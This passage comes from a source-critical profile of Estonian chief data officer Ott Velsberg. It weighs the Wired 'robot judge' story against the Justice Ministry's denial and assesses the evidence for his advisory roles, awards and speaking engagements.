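The Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* later stated that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019. It also claimed, without giving a source for the phrase, that he wanted to "eliminate the human element". This doesn't match his known statements. He had spoken of a leaner government, and Legal Cheek quotes him as saying AI would help if the number of civil servants fell. But in June 2019 he told Palmer the government was enhancing what people could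 do, not getting rid of them. In early 2020 he told Philps that at the unemployment agency, AI only makes a recommendation and an official decides.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice issued a denial on 16 February 2022, almost three years after the *Wired* article. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a public relations adviser called the article misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry was not developing an AI to replace human judges, either for small claims or in general court procedure.

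The same statement does describe plans that resemble parts of the story. The ministry wanted to automate steps in every type of court procedure, including procedural decisions where possible. This included the order for payment, a simplified procedure for money claims that the debtor does not dispute. One department in one courthouse handled these orders, which made up around half of all civil cases. Software already generated and sent the documents, and the ministry thought the procedure could become "autonomous or automatized" in future. It was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from judgments.

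Both versions therefore involve overloaded courts and small sums, but they differ over who would decide a dispute. *Wired*'s robot judge would weigh the documents and rule for one side, whereas a payment order requires no such judgement if nobody objects. According to AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026), by March 2026 the country had a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders based on what the parties supply.

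The ministry is almost certainly right that nobody built a robot judge. AI for Good's account of Velsberg's 2020 keynote reports that no process in the Estonian government was fully automated at the time, which rules out a robot judge settling cases since 2019. The ministry's claim that there had never been "even an ambition" is harder to accept in full. Palmer met Velsberg ten weeks after the article and found him "a little shaken" by the attention, yet she still called the robot judge his plan and quoted no denial from him. Perhaps he or someone at the justice ministry had talked loosely about automating small claims, and the magazine mistook the idea for a commissioned project. That would fit both accounts, but nobody has published the original request, if there was one.

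### Boards, lists and speeches

The firmest evidence of expert recognition comes from the OECD, which lists Velsberg as a member of its network of AI experts and of a group on AI computing power, efficiency and resilience. It classes him as a government member, so he was probably chosen partly for his office as well as for his expertise.

His advisory seats in Estonia are less certain. The biography on the OECD page lists the board of statistics, a board for Estonian language technology and the IT Academy's advisory board on AI and machine learning. The e-Governance Conference used almost the same text in 2022, so the two pages count as one source. The seats are plausible for someone in his post, but they would need confirmation from the boards. He reported to the Statistics Council in 2021, which doesn't show that he was a member.

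One of Velsberg's distinctions is documented by the organisation that awarded it. Apolitical's *The Government AI 100* (2026) lists him under AI strategy and vision. Apolitical, an online network and training provider for public servants, gathered names through its own research and nominations, scored them, and had three outside experts review the shortlist. The list is still an editorial selection by a company that works with governments, and Velsberg's entry repeats much of his standard biography, including the word "trendsetter".

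Profiles of Velsberg often describe Estonia as a trendsetter. The OECD biography credits him with leading the country to "trendsetter status" in data governance, open data and AI. Singapore Technology Week's *Dr Ott Velsberg* (2025) and the Creative Bureaucracy Festival say Estonia gained a "reputation as a trendsetter" under his leadership, and The Innovator introduces its interview with nearly the same sentence. The Singapore page also calls him a "renowned Estonian IT specialist", as does Rutkowska, word for word. The similar wording suggests that he or his office supplied a biography to organisers and that journalists then copied it. Breaking the Huddle's *The One with the Estonia Chief Data Officer* calls him a "Global AI Thought Leader", but this is a podcast's publicity for its own guest.

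International rankings give Estonia's reputation some independent support. Velsberg told Rutkowska that the country had climbed from 24th to third place in the OECD's index of open government data and had reached fourth in a European index. Many agencies contributed to the work those rankings measure.

Organisers in several countries invited Velsberg to speak. Besides Canberra and the AI for Good keynote, he had a keynote and a panel at the 2022 e-Governance Conference and was on the programme of MyData that year. He also had slots at ITAPA and the Creative Bureaucracy Festival in 2026. Event programmes are better evidence that he was invited than that he appeared. For example, Singapore Technology Week listed him for its main stage on 8 and 9 October 2025, while The Innovator places him at the Tallinn Digital Summit, which took place on 9 and 10 October.
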